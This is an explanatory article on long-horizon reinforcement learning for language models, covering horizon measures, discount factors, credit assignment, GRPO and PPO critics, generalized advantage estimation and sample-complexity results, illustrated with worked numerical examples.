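# Long-horizon reinforcement learning in frontier language models

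## What long-horizon reinforcement learning is

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a procedure scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make the actions that led to good scores more likely. Long-horizon reinforcement learning applies this method to tasks of many steps, where the score comes long after most of the actions it depends on, and often only once, at the end. Researchers studied the problem of learning from delayed scores in mazes, games and simulated robots before large language models existed. The problem now arises in language models too, because developers train them to use tools over many rounds.

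The number of steps that makes a task "long" is not well settled, because it depends on what one counts as a step. Two reasonable ways of counting can differ by a factor of thousands on the same task.

### A model that repairs a program

A language model asked to fix a software bug, for example, starts with a bug report, a copy of the source code and a command line. It opens a file, searches for a function, changes three lines, runs the program, reads the error message and changes the lines again. It eventually marks the job finished, and hidden tests then run on the changed code.

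*Part 1* of OpenAI's introduction to reinforcement learning defines a policy as a rule for deciding what actions to take. A language model is a policy because it assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one), given all the text so far. Whatever the model writes is an action. The environment is everything the model acts on, which here means the files, the command line and the tests.

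The state is a complete description of the environment at one moment. The model never has the full state, only observations such as the files it has opened and the error messages it has received. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *AgentGym-RL* (2025) describe such tasks as partially observable Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting for acting on incomplete information.

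An episode is one complete attempt, from the bug report to the test result. A rollout is an episode that the current model generates for training, though many writers use the two words interchangeably. A turn is one stretch of model output within an episode, ending in a tool call or an answer, followed by the environment's response. In *SAPO* (2026), a paper on training models for multi-turn tasks, each turn contains reasoning followed by a command, and only the command reaches the environment.

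A reward is a number that scores what happened. The sum of the rewards over an episode is the return,

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t} r_t,$$

where $\tau$ stands for the record of the episode and $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which means the average over all the different episodes that the policy might produce.

Suppose the model receives a reward of 1 if all the hidden tests pass and 0 otherwise. This is an outcome reward, because it scores only the final result. The developer could also add process rewards for progress along the way, such as 0.1 for reproducing the bug and 0.1 for finding the right file. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) includes both kinds in its reward function, which gives one value for completing the task, another for progress at a single step, and zero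 otherwise. If the developer uses only the outcome reward, every turn before the last receives zero, whether it was useless or decisive.

### Preferences, checkable answers and tool use

Developers trained language models with reinforcement learning for some years before they had to deal with long episodes. In preference training, people rank alternative replies to the same prompt, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the rankings, and the language model then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Each episode consists of one prompt, one reply and one score. The usual example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, which used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) to raise the reward model's score, according to *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn interaction. *Scaling to Long Horizons* (2026), AI Engineer's write-up of a talk by Ross Taylor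 and Chengxi Taylor of General Reasoning, reports that human evaluators preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Training on checkable answers keeps the same structure but replaces the reward model with a fixed check, such as the known solution to a mathematics problem or the tests for a programming exercise. The replies also grew longer. Ross Taylor described an early, unpublished attempt at Meta with the Llama 2 model, whose context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) held roughly 4,000 tokens. Mathematics scores rose, but his team did not see the reflection and backtracking that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 later became known for. In hindsight, he attributes the difference to better base models, more computing power and larger context windows, though no controlled experiment backs this explanation.

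The objective is simple for both kinds of training. *RAGEN* (2025) writes it as the expected value of $R(s,a)$, the reward for reply $a$ to prompt $s$, with no sum over time. Zhang and colleagues call this a "degenerate" decision process, with a horizon of one step ($T=1$), and include both preference training and training on checkable answers in this class.

In multi-turn training on tool use, the environment responds after each model output. In *AgentGym-RL*, the model alternates between acting and receiving observations, and gets an outcome reward between 0 and 1 after $N$ turns. Besides making episodes longer, this means the model's own actions determine which situations it learns from, because a bad edit in turn 30 is still in the file at turn 200. The episode also includes text the model did not write, such as error messages, which it may have had no way to predict.

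Multi-turn training episodes can be short. A model that makes two web searches and then answers finishes in three turns. "Agentic" reinforcement learning, the common name for training on tool use, therefore includes episodes that are not long-horizon.

### Five measures of length

Two invented examples help compare the units. In the first, a coding episode, a model repairs a bug in 240 turns over three hours, generating 180,000 tokens, an average of 750 per turn. A skilled programmer would need a working day to do the same. The only reward comes from one test result at the end. In the second, a model answers a maths problem in a single reply of 12,000 tokens, nearly all of it reasoning, and the final number is checked once against the known solution.

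| Measure | Coding episode | Maths answer |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 240: long | 1: as short as possible |
| Generated tokens | 180,000: long | 12,000: long |
| Running time | 3 hours: long | about 4 minutes, at 50 tokens a second: short |
| Skilled-human time | a working day: long | depends on the problem: open |
| Longest feedback delay | 240 turns, or 180,000 tokens: long | 1 turn: short; or 12,000 tokens: long |

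The coding episode is long by every measure, so the choice of unit hardly matters. The maths answer is harder to classify. It easily meets a criterion of 100 timesteps, such as the one the Forecasting Research Institute used in a 2024 forecasting question, if a timestep is a token, but fails if a timestep is a turn.

*Turn-PPO* (2025) formulates the training problem in two ways, treating either each token or each whole turn as an action. The model samples individual tokens, and training changes their probabilities, so the token seems the more natural unit for counting how many separate choices an update has to adjust. But the environment reacts only to complete commands, so *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* attaches each reward to the marker that closes the model's output. The turn therefore seems the more natural unit for judging whether a system learned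 to act over a long stretch.

Running time depends partly on the speed of the computer. At 50 tokens a second, writing the coding episode's 180,000 tokens takes one hour, and compiling and testing would take the other two. A faster computer would reduce the running time without changing the learning problem. Skilled-human time has no fixed relation to any of the other measures, since a model may need thousands of tokens for something an expert sees at a glance.

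Feedback delay is the number of steps, or the time, between an action and the reward that depends on it. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) defines this precisely as "credit assignment length". In any given situation, the best available action takes some number of steps, counting the current one, to earn more total reward than any worse action would have. A policy's credit assignment length is the largest such number across the situations it meets, and a task's is the smallest length among its optimal policies. If the only reward comes at the final step $T$, the length is $T$, because a good first action brings no extra reward before then.

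The word "horizon" also causes confusion. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or interactions it requires, and treats it as a property of the task alone. For training, the number of steps the model actually took also matters. If a better model made the same repair in 60 turns instead of 240, it would train on episodes a quarter as long, although the task is the same.

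Chen and colleagues also distinguish the horizon from long context, which is how many tokens a model can attend to at once, and from long-term memory, which is whether information survives from one step or session to another. Ni and colleagues built mazes that test memory of early observations separately from credit assignment, which is working out which early action led to a late reward. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, helped with memory across up to 1,500 steps but not with long-term credit assignment. The experiments used small test tasks, not language models, so the result may not fully carry over. Either way, a million-token context window is not evidence that a model has learned from late rewards.

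### Training horizon and METR's time horizon

A system's training horizon is the length of the episodes it learned from, in a stated unit. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, publishes a similar-sounding "time horizon", which measures ability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks and defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time these people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the figure for public models at success rates of 50% and 80%. Readers cannot infer the length of a model's training episodes from either figure. A model trained only on short episodes could reach a time horizon of several hours if the skills carry over, and a model trained on 240-turn episodes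 could still fail at most of them. METR (2026) also warns that time horizons are 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer use than for software tasks, partly because of poor perception, and perception has little to do with the length of training episodes.

### The discount factor

One more "horizon" comes from the training objective. Many formulations multiply later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1:

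$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate reward. If every step gave a reward of 1 forever, the discounted sum would be $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, the same as 100 steps without discounting. This number is called the effective horizon, and it is roughly how far ahead rewards still have much weight in the objective. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* also lists $1/(1-\gamma)$, but uses "effective horizon" only for the half-life, $\ln(1/2)/\ln\gamma$, which is 69 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$.

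The choice of $\gamma$ can change which behaviour is best. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which an agent can go left or right. The right branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, so its discounted value is $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$. This value peaks at 12.5 when $\gamma = 0.5$. It is close to 0 when $\gamma$ is near 0, because the 50 is heavily discounted, and when $\gamma$ is near 1, because the −50 nearly cancels the 50. The best policy therefore goes right for intermediate values of $\gamma$ and left for very small or very large ones.

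The effect of a discount factor depends on whether it is applied per turn or per token. If $\gamma = 0.99$ is applied per turn in the coding episode, the test result still carries about 9% of its weight at the first turn. If it is applied per token, the weight at the first token is below $10^{-780}$. Keeping that weight at 9% would require a per-token $\gamma$ of about 0.999987. The effective horizon would then be about 75,000 tokens, which matches the 100-turn horizon of the per-turn discount at 750 tokens per turn.

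With $\gamma = 1$, there is no discounting and the formula gives no finite value, so the only limit is the end of the episode. Zhang and colleagues use $\gamma = 1$ for single replies and a value below 1 in their general formula for multi-turn training. According to OpenAI's introduction, practitioners often optimise the undiscounted return but use a discount factor when they estimate future reward. A $\gamma$ in a technical report may therefore describe only that estimate, without showing whether the training objective was discounted.

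### Frequent rewards and a single reward

Tasks with equally long episodes can differ in how hard they are to learn. Ni and colleagues estimated the credit assignment length for a range of existing test tasks, including two groups of simulated-robot tasks that both run for up to 1,000 steps. The length is short in the PyBullet benchmark but the full 1,000 steps in episodic MuJoCo, where the environment holds back all reward until the last step.

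The coding episode could likewise have contained 240 small, unrelated bugs instead of one large one, with one turn to fix each bug and a test immediately after. It would still have 240 turns, 180,000 tokens and, if the tests were slow, three hours of running time. But the model would get feedback on each repair within a turn, so it would in effect be learning 240 short tasks in one file. A developer could truthfully report training on 240-turn episodes in either case.

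*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists delayed rewards and sparse rewards as separate problems. It describes delay as the distance in time between an action and its reward, and sparsity as how little information the rewards carry. If every edit got its score exactly 50 turns later, rewards would be frequent but delayed. A single reward at the end of an episode would be sparse, but if only the last action affected it, the delay would be one step. The original coding episode has both problems, since its one test result is the only reward for all 240 turns and arrives up to three hours after the choices that decided it.

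## Why a reward at the end says little about each step

When the hidden tests pass after 240 turns of repair work, the developer knows that the episode succeeded but not which turns were responsible. The model may have found the faulty function at turn 12, spent the next hundred turns on an unrelated file, broken something at turn 150 and repaired it at turn 200. Working out how much each turn contributed is called the credit assignment problem.

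Marvin Minsky described the problem in 1961. A chess program learns at the end whether it has won or lost, after making a vast number of internal decisions. Minsky considered giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit, but thought this could work only where the decisions were largely independent, which limits the problems such a machine can solve. An early program by Friedberg generated short computer programs at random and reinforced the individual instructions of those that worked, but it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky blamed poor credit assignment. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, credit the term "credit assignment" to Minsky and a later textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, and note that the psychologist Hull wrote of the "distal reward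 problem" in 1943.

### The policy gradient

Most reinforcement learning for language models rests on one formula, the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Psi_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $J(\theta)$ is the expected return. The gradient $\nabla_\theta J(\theta)$ is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the expected return fastest. The probability that the model assigns to action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ is $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, and for a language model the situation is the text so far. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the parameter change that makes this action more likely. The weight $\Psi_t$ scales this change, and a negative weight reverses it, making the action less likely. Developers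 estimate the expected value, $\mathbb{E}$, from a batch of rollouts.

Several choices of $\Psi_t$ give the right gradient on average. The simplest is the whole return $R(\tau)$. Another is the sum of only those rewards that come after action $t$, since no action can change a reward that has already arrived. This removes some noise when rewards arrive throughout the episode. But if the only reward comes at step $T$, then for every $t$

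$$r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T = r_T = R(\tau),$$

so both choices give every step the same weight. After a successful repair, the update makes all 240 turns more likely, including the hundred wasted ones. After a failure with a reward of 0, it changes nothing.

The method still works because of what happens over many episodes. In any one situation, the pushes on the different possible actions cancel out if the model samples each action as often as its probability says and all of them get the same weight:

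$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

A useless action is reinforced whenever it appears in a successful episode, but so are its alternatives, so on average its probability doesn't change. Episodes that include a helpful action succeed more often than those with its alternatives, so on average the helpful action becomes more likely. Credit assignment here relies entirely on this averaging, which is difficult because it needs many episodes.

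### Baselines and GRPO

Because the pushes cancel, a developer can subtract a baseline $b(s_t)$ from the weight without changing the average gradient. The baseline can be any number that does not depend on the action taken at step $t$. Suppose a task is so easy that the model always earns a reward of 1. Without a baseline, every update makes the sampled actions more likely just because the model sampled them. With a baseline of 1, every weight is 0 and the model does not change.

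A good baseline is the return one would expect in that situation anyway. Let $V(s_t)$ be the expected return from situation $s_t$ if the model carries on as usual, and $Q(s_t, a_t)$ the expected return after it takes action $a_t$ there. The difference is the advantage:

$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t).$$

According to Schulman and colleagues, using the advantage as the weight gives almost the lowest possible variance. But $Q$ and $V$ are unknown, so training has to estimate them. To do this, PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, adds a critic, a second network trained to predict future reward.

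Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without a critic. The current model attempts the same task $G$ times, and each rollout $i$ gets the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token that the model wrote in rollout $i$ receives this one number. If 4 of 16 rollouts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each token in a successful rollout gets a weight of about +1.73 and each token in a failed one about −0.58. Some later variants leave out the division by the standard deviation.

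In the original experiments, the model wrote 64 solutions to each maths question, none longer than 1,024 tokens. It evidently learned something from one reward per solution, since its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

Multi-turn training applies one advantage to far more text than single-turn training does. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that all turns of an episode share that advantage, which becomes a bigger problem in longer episodes because one result has to supervise more turns. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, mentions a software-engineering setup whose episodes averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. In that setup, a wrong tool call at turn 3 of a failed episode gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of sensible turns after it.

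The group average is also a baseline only for the start of the task. Once the model has found and fixed the bug, success may be 95% likely, so the remaining turns deserve little credit for it. GRPO still compares the result with the 25% chance of success before the first turn.

### Noise from all the other steps

A small calculation shows how the need for episodes can grow. Suppose that each of $T$ steps adds an independent random amount with variance 1 to the return. At one of these steps the model chooses option A in half of the episodes and option B in the other half, and A is better by 0.5. The return has a variance of about $T$, nearly all of it from the other steps. With $n$ episodes in total, $n/2$ for each option, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

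$$\sqrt{\frac{T}{n/2} + \frac{T}{n/2}} = 2\sqrt{\frac{T}{n}}.$$

The difference of 0.5 equals two standard errors when $4\sqrt{T/n} = 0.5$, or $n = 64T$. Detecting it at that level takes 640 episodes of 10 steps, 15,360 episodes of 240 steps, or 64,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. Training never makes this comparison explicitly, but its update for that step averages the same noisy returns. Schulman and colleagues explain the difficulty in general terms by noting that the effect of one action is mixed up with the effects of the actions before and after it.

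This growth also occurs with a pass-or-fail reward. The reward's variance never exceeds 0.25, but a single step has less effect on the chance of passing as the episode gets longer. If the episode passes whenever the sum in the example is above a threshold near its middle, the requirement rises to roughly $100T$ episodes, because a pass-or-fail reward discards information about how close the sum was to the threshold.

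The example assumes that the noise is spread evenly over the steps. If one choice instead raises the chance of success from 25% to 75%, about a dozen episodes are enough to show the difference by the same standard, whether each episode has 10 steps or 1,000. Real solutions may be closer to this second case. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) estimated the chance of a correct answer before and after each reasoning step in a sample of MATH solutions, and most steps hardly changed it. One weight per episode works reasonably well for maths answers, and Zhang gives the small number of critical decisions as one reason.

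Zhang expects the problem to be much worse for agents, and estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action at 100 turns is roughly a hundredth of its single-turn value. This estimate comes from a scaling argument, not a measurement. In the example above, going from 1 step to 100 multiplies the variance and the number of episodes needed by 100, but it multiplies the typical size of the noise by only 10. Experiments are needed to determine how fast the required number of episodes grows on real language-model tasks.

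### Long tasks that almost never succeed

On a long task, there may be no successes to compare with failures, which is a separate problem from noise. Suppose a task requires every step to be right, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.99. Over 100 steps, it succeeds about 37% of the time, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. Over 1,000 steps, it succeeds about once in 23,000 rollouts.

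| Steps in the task | One rollout succeeds | All 16 rollouts fail | All 16 rollouts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | almost never | 20% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.07% | almost never |
| 240 | 9% | 22% | almost never |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99.93% | almost never |

GRPO can learn only from a group with mixed results. If all 16 rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Implementations such as the one in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), a paper on video reasoning, add a small constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage zero. The rollouts then contribute nothing to the update, except through any separate penalty that keeps the model close to a reference version. The same happens when every rollout succeeds, which is why even the 10-step task would waste a fifth of its groups.

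At 1,000 steps, only about one group in 1,450 would contain a success. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the lack of any correct rollout on difficult questions a critical challenge, and reports that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters such questions out. This keeps groups with no successes out of the update, but the model then gets no training on the tasks it most needs to learn.

Small gains in reliability per step can greatly raise the success rate on long tasks. If the probability of success per step rose from 0.99 to 0.999, the 1,000-step task would succeed 37% of the time, and nearly every group would contain both successes and failures. Most real work is also more forgiving than this example. A coding model can notice a failed test and undo the edit, so one mistake need not ruin the episode, and 99% reliability per turn may then give a much higher success rate than in the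 example.

### What discounting does to early steps

With a discount factor, the steps no longer share one weight, but their weights depend on position rather than on what each step contributed. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of $0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$. If the only reward comes at the end of a 1,000-step episode, the last steps get nearly its full value and the first ones get about 23,000 times less. A decisive choice at the start therefore gets far less credit than a trivial one at the end.

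A discount can still be useful when the objective is undiscounted. Schulman and colleagues use it purely to reduce noise. When rewards arrive throughout an episode, ignoring those far in the future removes much of the randomness that other actions cause, but it also introduces bias, because it drops any real effect that appears well beyond the effective horizon. When the only reward comes at the end, it is far in the future for early steps, so the discount removes their signal along with the noise. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.9999 would restore the first step's weight to about 90%, but it would also bring back the noise.

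### Waiting for the result or trusting a forecast

So far every weight has come from the actual result. The alternative is to predict the result and score each action by how much it changes the prediction. Arthur Samuel's checkers program did something similar in the 1950s. It compared its direct evaluation of a position with the evaluation it reached by looking several moves ahead, and used the difference to learn at every move. In the 1980s Sutton developed the idea into a general method called temporal-difference learning. Gerald Tesauro used it in the 1990s to build TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned by playing against itself and came to rival the world's best players.

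The method relies on a critic's estimate of $V$. At each step, one computes the temporal-difference error

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

which is the reward just received, plus the forecast after the action, minus the forecast before it. A positive error means that things now look better than they did a step earlier. The critic learns from these errors too, by moving each forecast towards the next one. Learning one estimate from another in this way is called bootstrapping.

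If the critic is exact, $\delta_t$ is a correct estimate of the advantage on average, is available immediately, and doesn't depend on luck in the next 200 turns. Errors in the critic make $\delta_t$ systematically wrong, and more episodes will not correct this bias. The full return is right on average but noisy, and it requires waiting until the episode ends. Schulman and colleagues regard bias as more harmful than noise because it can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited data.

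Their generalized advantage estimation (GAE) lets the developer choose a point in between. It adds up the current and all later errors, with less and less weight on the later ones:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

At $\lambda = 0$, only the immediate change in forecast counts. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate forecasts cancel because each is added once and subtracted once, leaving the actual return minus $V(s_t)$. For values in between, the formula is a weighted average of estimates that use the critic's forecast from one step ahead, two steps ahead, three steps ahead and so on.

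The effect appears in a hypothetical ending to the coding episode with four turns left, no discounting, and a critic whose forecasts of success are exact.

| Turn | Forecast before | Forecast after | Weight at λ = 0 | Weight at λ = 0.5 | Weight at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the faulty function | 0.30 | 0.55 | +0.25 | +0.26 | +0.70 |
| Opens an irrelevant file | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | +0.025 | +0.45 |
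| Deletes a needed check | 0.55 | 0.20 | −0.35 | +0.05 | +0.45 |
| Rewrites the function; tests pass | 0.20 | 1 (result) | +0.80 | +0.80 | +0.80 |

At $\lambda = 1$, the harmful third turn gets a positive weight because the model later recovered. Over many episodes this error would average out, because episodes where the model deletes the check fail more often. At $\lambda = 0$, the turn gets a negative weight even in this single episode. But if the critic overlooked the damage and still predicted 0.55 after the third turn, that weight would be 0, both here and in every other episode where the critic made the same mistake.

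In experiments with simulated walking robots, Schulman and colleagues found that the best $\lambda$ was much lower than the best $\gamma$. They suggest this is probably because lowering $\lambda$ adds little bias when the critic is reasonably accurate, whereas lowering $\gamma$ adds bias however good the critic is. A higher $\lambda$ seems to work better for language models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared PPO with GRPO on MATH, using a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active at a time. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at $\lambda = 0.95$, the default in most open-source implementations, but came close to it at $\lambda = 1$.

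If a step is a token and $\gamma$ is 1, $\lambda = 0.95$ reduces the weight of a temporal-difference error 100 tokens later to 0.6%. In a long solution, the final result therefore affects the advantage estimates for early tokens almost entirely through the critic's forecasts. *TPPO* (2026) shows that when $\gamma = \lambda = 1$ and the only reward comes at the end, the advantage is the final reward minus $V(s_t)$. The critic is then only a baseline, so its mistakes add noise but no bias. PPO's improvement at this setting fits the idea that the critic's forecasts were not good enough to rely on, though the comparison did not test the critic itself.

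### Why critics struggle with long text

A critic learns by comparing its forecasts with the returns that followed. With a single final reward and no discounting, all 180,000 tokens of the coding episode have the same target, either 1 or 0. A thousand such episodes provide 180 million training examples but only a thousand independent results. *DeepSeekMath* says that rewarding only the last token may make it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token.

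The critic also has to judge situations it has never seen. Schulman and colleagues described their robots with at most 33 numbers, and similar positions came up often. A language model's situation is its whole text history, which is almost certainly unique after a few thousand tokens. The critic has to predict from that text whether a half-finished argument or repair will work. Long reasoning makes this harder because the model often revises its earlier conclusions. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that a partial response is a poor guide to the final reward if the model may later revise or contradict it. In tool use, part of the environment is also hidden. Two episodes with identical text so far may differ in a file the model has not opened, and the critic can at best predict their average reward.

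A critic can easily reduce its error by forecasting the task's average success rate, whatever the model has done so far. *Hista and Numca* (2026) reports that critics trained with PPO regularly degenerate into a simplistic baseline that offers little guidance. To measure this, the paper compares the critic's forecasts at states from the middle of rollouts with the average result of many sampled continuations.

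Kazemnejad and colleagues ran a similar check on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on MATH, using 256 continuations from each reasoning step as the reference. The share of the critic's forecasts within 0.05 of the reference started low and rose to about 65% over training. When they sampled five possible next steps from the same point, the critic gave the best one the highest forecast little more often than chance for most of training. Its errors grew towards the end of a solution, perhaps because later steps are more varied, whereas openings resemble the training data and a critic can partly memorise them.

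The same critics looked well trained by a standard measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in returns. A critic can probably do this by telling easy problems from hard ones, but credit assignment requires telling good steps from bad ones within the same problem.

The result also helps explain why GRPO can compete with PPO although it does not distinguish between steps. A critic that barely ranks steps better than chance adds little, and removing it saves memory. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the critic and its training data structures took up 112 gigabytes. More accurate credit did help, though. Accuracy rose when Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with averages over sampled continuations and kept the rest of PPO unchanged. All this evidence comes from single maths answers. Critics may do even worse over hundreds of turns, or somewhat better where tool results, such as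 the number of tests passed, make progress visible in the text.

### Exploration and credit assignment

Exploration means trying enough different actions to find ones that work. Credit assignment means working out which actions led to the results, so it starts only afterwards. Both get harder on long tasks with a single reward. They are easy to confuse because the model fails to improve in either case, but a method can solve one without solving the other.

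Suppose the only way to fix a bug is to start the debugger with an unusual option, which the model tries once in a million rollouts. Knowing exactly which steps mattered in the other rollouts would not single out that option, because the policy gradient can directly reinforce only actions that appear in the data. If the model instead fixes the bug in half its rollouts, it has enough successes to learn from, but when all 240 turns in each success get the same weight, it may need thousands more rollouts to learn which turns to keep.

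The two problems interact in the 1,000-step task with its 0.004% success rate. An exact critic would help greatly even without a single success. A rollout that went wrong at step 900 had a 36% chance of success just before, and an exact critic would register the drop to zero at that step. But a critic has to learn these values from results. If every rollout so far has failed, it learns to predict 0 everywhere, and all its temporal-difference errors become zero. Better credit assignment therefore requires some exploration to succeed first.

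*R³L* (2026), a training method for language models, has separate components for exploration and credit assignment, which it calls language-guided exploration and pivotal credit. Kazemnejad and colleagues argue that the balance between the two has changed. Older reinforcement learning usually started from a random policy, so computing power was best used to collect more experience. A pretrained language model already succeeds at many tasks some of the time, so it is worth using more computing power to get each update right. This reasoning applies when a group of rollouts contains a few successes. When a task is so long that nearly every group contains none, the developer first has to produce some, for instance by starting with shorter or easier versions of the task.

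## How the cost of learning grows with the length of the task

Starting with shorter versions of a task saves effort only if longer versions require more training. How much more they require depends partly on whether a developer counts the episodes a model needs before it performs well or the total number of steps in those episodes. If a task ten times as long took the same number of episodes to learn, it would still take ten times as many steps and roughly ten times as many generated tokens. Theorists usually count episodes and experimenters often count steps, so their results may be consistent even when they seem to conflict.

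### When a longer task needs hardly any more episodes

The simplest case is the contextual bandit, in which an episode has one step. The system sees a situation, picks an action and gets a reward. With $S$ possible situations and $A$ possible actions, it needs about $SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to find a policy whose expected return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

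In 2018 Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal asked how much harder the problem becomes when an episode has $H$ steps. To compare episodes of different lengths fairly, they kept the total reward of each episode between 0 and 1. They conjectured that the number of episodes must grow in proportion to $H$, to about $SAH/\varepsilon^2$.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, disproved the conjecture. They constructed an algorithm for which the number of episodes grows only with powers of $\log H$, although its running time is exponential in the number of states and actions. Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, then found an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and needs about

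$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{S^2A}{\varepsilon}$$

episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 10 states, 4 actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this comes to 8,000 episodes. At 1,000 steps per episode, the conjectured minimum would have been 4 million.

Longer tasks require few extra episodes here because a long episode in an environment with few states keeps returning to the same ones. With 10 states and 1,000 steps, an episode visits each state 100 times on average, so it provides a lot of evidence about each. The algorithm of Wang and colleagues records what followed each action in each state. It can then evaluate a new policy without running it, by joining recorded steps into an artificial episode. The total number of steps still grows roughly in proportion to $H$, because each episode has $H$ steps.

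### Why the proofs do not cover language models

Tasks with a single pass-or-fail reward satisfy the assumption that the total reward is at most 1, but language models are far from satisfying the assumption of a small set of states. A model's state is all the text so far, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ different texts of only ten tokens. With that many states, the formula gives a number of episodes too large to be useful, and there are almost no shared states at which to join recorded steps.

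The proofs also assume that an action in a given state has the same effects at step 3 as at step 300. Zhang, Ji and Du note that without this assumption, the total reward lost during learning must grow by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$. By the standard conversion, this means $H$ times as many episodes, the same growth that Jiang and Agarwal conjectured. Their algorithm also gives a bonus to actions it has little data on, which steers it towards unfamiliar states, whereas GRPO samples from the current model without such a bonus.

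Other theorists have replaced the small set of states with assumptions about how states resemble each other. According to Wang and colleagues, in nearly all of that work the number of episodes needed still grows as a power of $H$. The only exceptions they knew of require actions to have fully predictable effects. Adding a token to a text has a fully predictable effect, but running a web search usually doesn't.

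The theory shows that a task's length alone need not make it hard to learn. The number of separate things the system has to learn may matter more, and a longer task doesn't always have more of them.

### A controlled test with handwritten digits

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, varied the horizon while keeping the skill to be learned the same. At each step, a neural network classified a random handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset and received an immediate reward of 1 for a correct label or 0 for a wrong one. The label had no effect on the next digit, so ideally each label would get credit only for its own reward.

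The researchers then made credit assignment worse on purpose. They set $\lambda = 1$ and used the discount factor $\gamma = 1 - 2/(h+1)$, with horizons $h$ from 1 to 256. At $h = 1$, $\gamma$ is 0 and each label gets only its own reward. At $h = 256$, $\gamma$ is about 0.992 and each label also gets credit for many later rewards that it could not have influenced. The noise in the policy gradient is then approximately

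$$\Sigma + \Pi\left(h + \frac{1}{h} - 2\right),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the noise inherent in the task and $\Pi$ measures the noise from wrongly assigned credit. The second term is zero at $h = 1$ and grows almost linearly for large $h$. More data can average out the extra noise, so the number of steps needed should be about $a + bh$, with $a$ and $b$ depending on the network and the target accuracy.

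The number of digits a network needed to reach 99% accuracy followed this formula closely, although the fit was worse for short horizons and large networks. The fixed part $a$ matters for short tasks. If $a$ were 100 times $b$, raising $h$ from 1 to 10 would increase the number of digits needed by only 9%, but raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 would multiply that number by about nine. The result is compatible with the theory because this count is in steps. Dividing it by $h$ gives the number of stretches of length $h$, $a/h + b$, which does not grow as $h$ increases.

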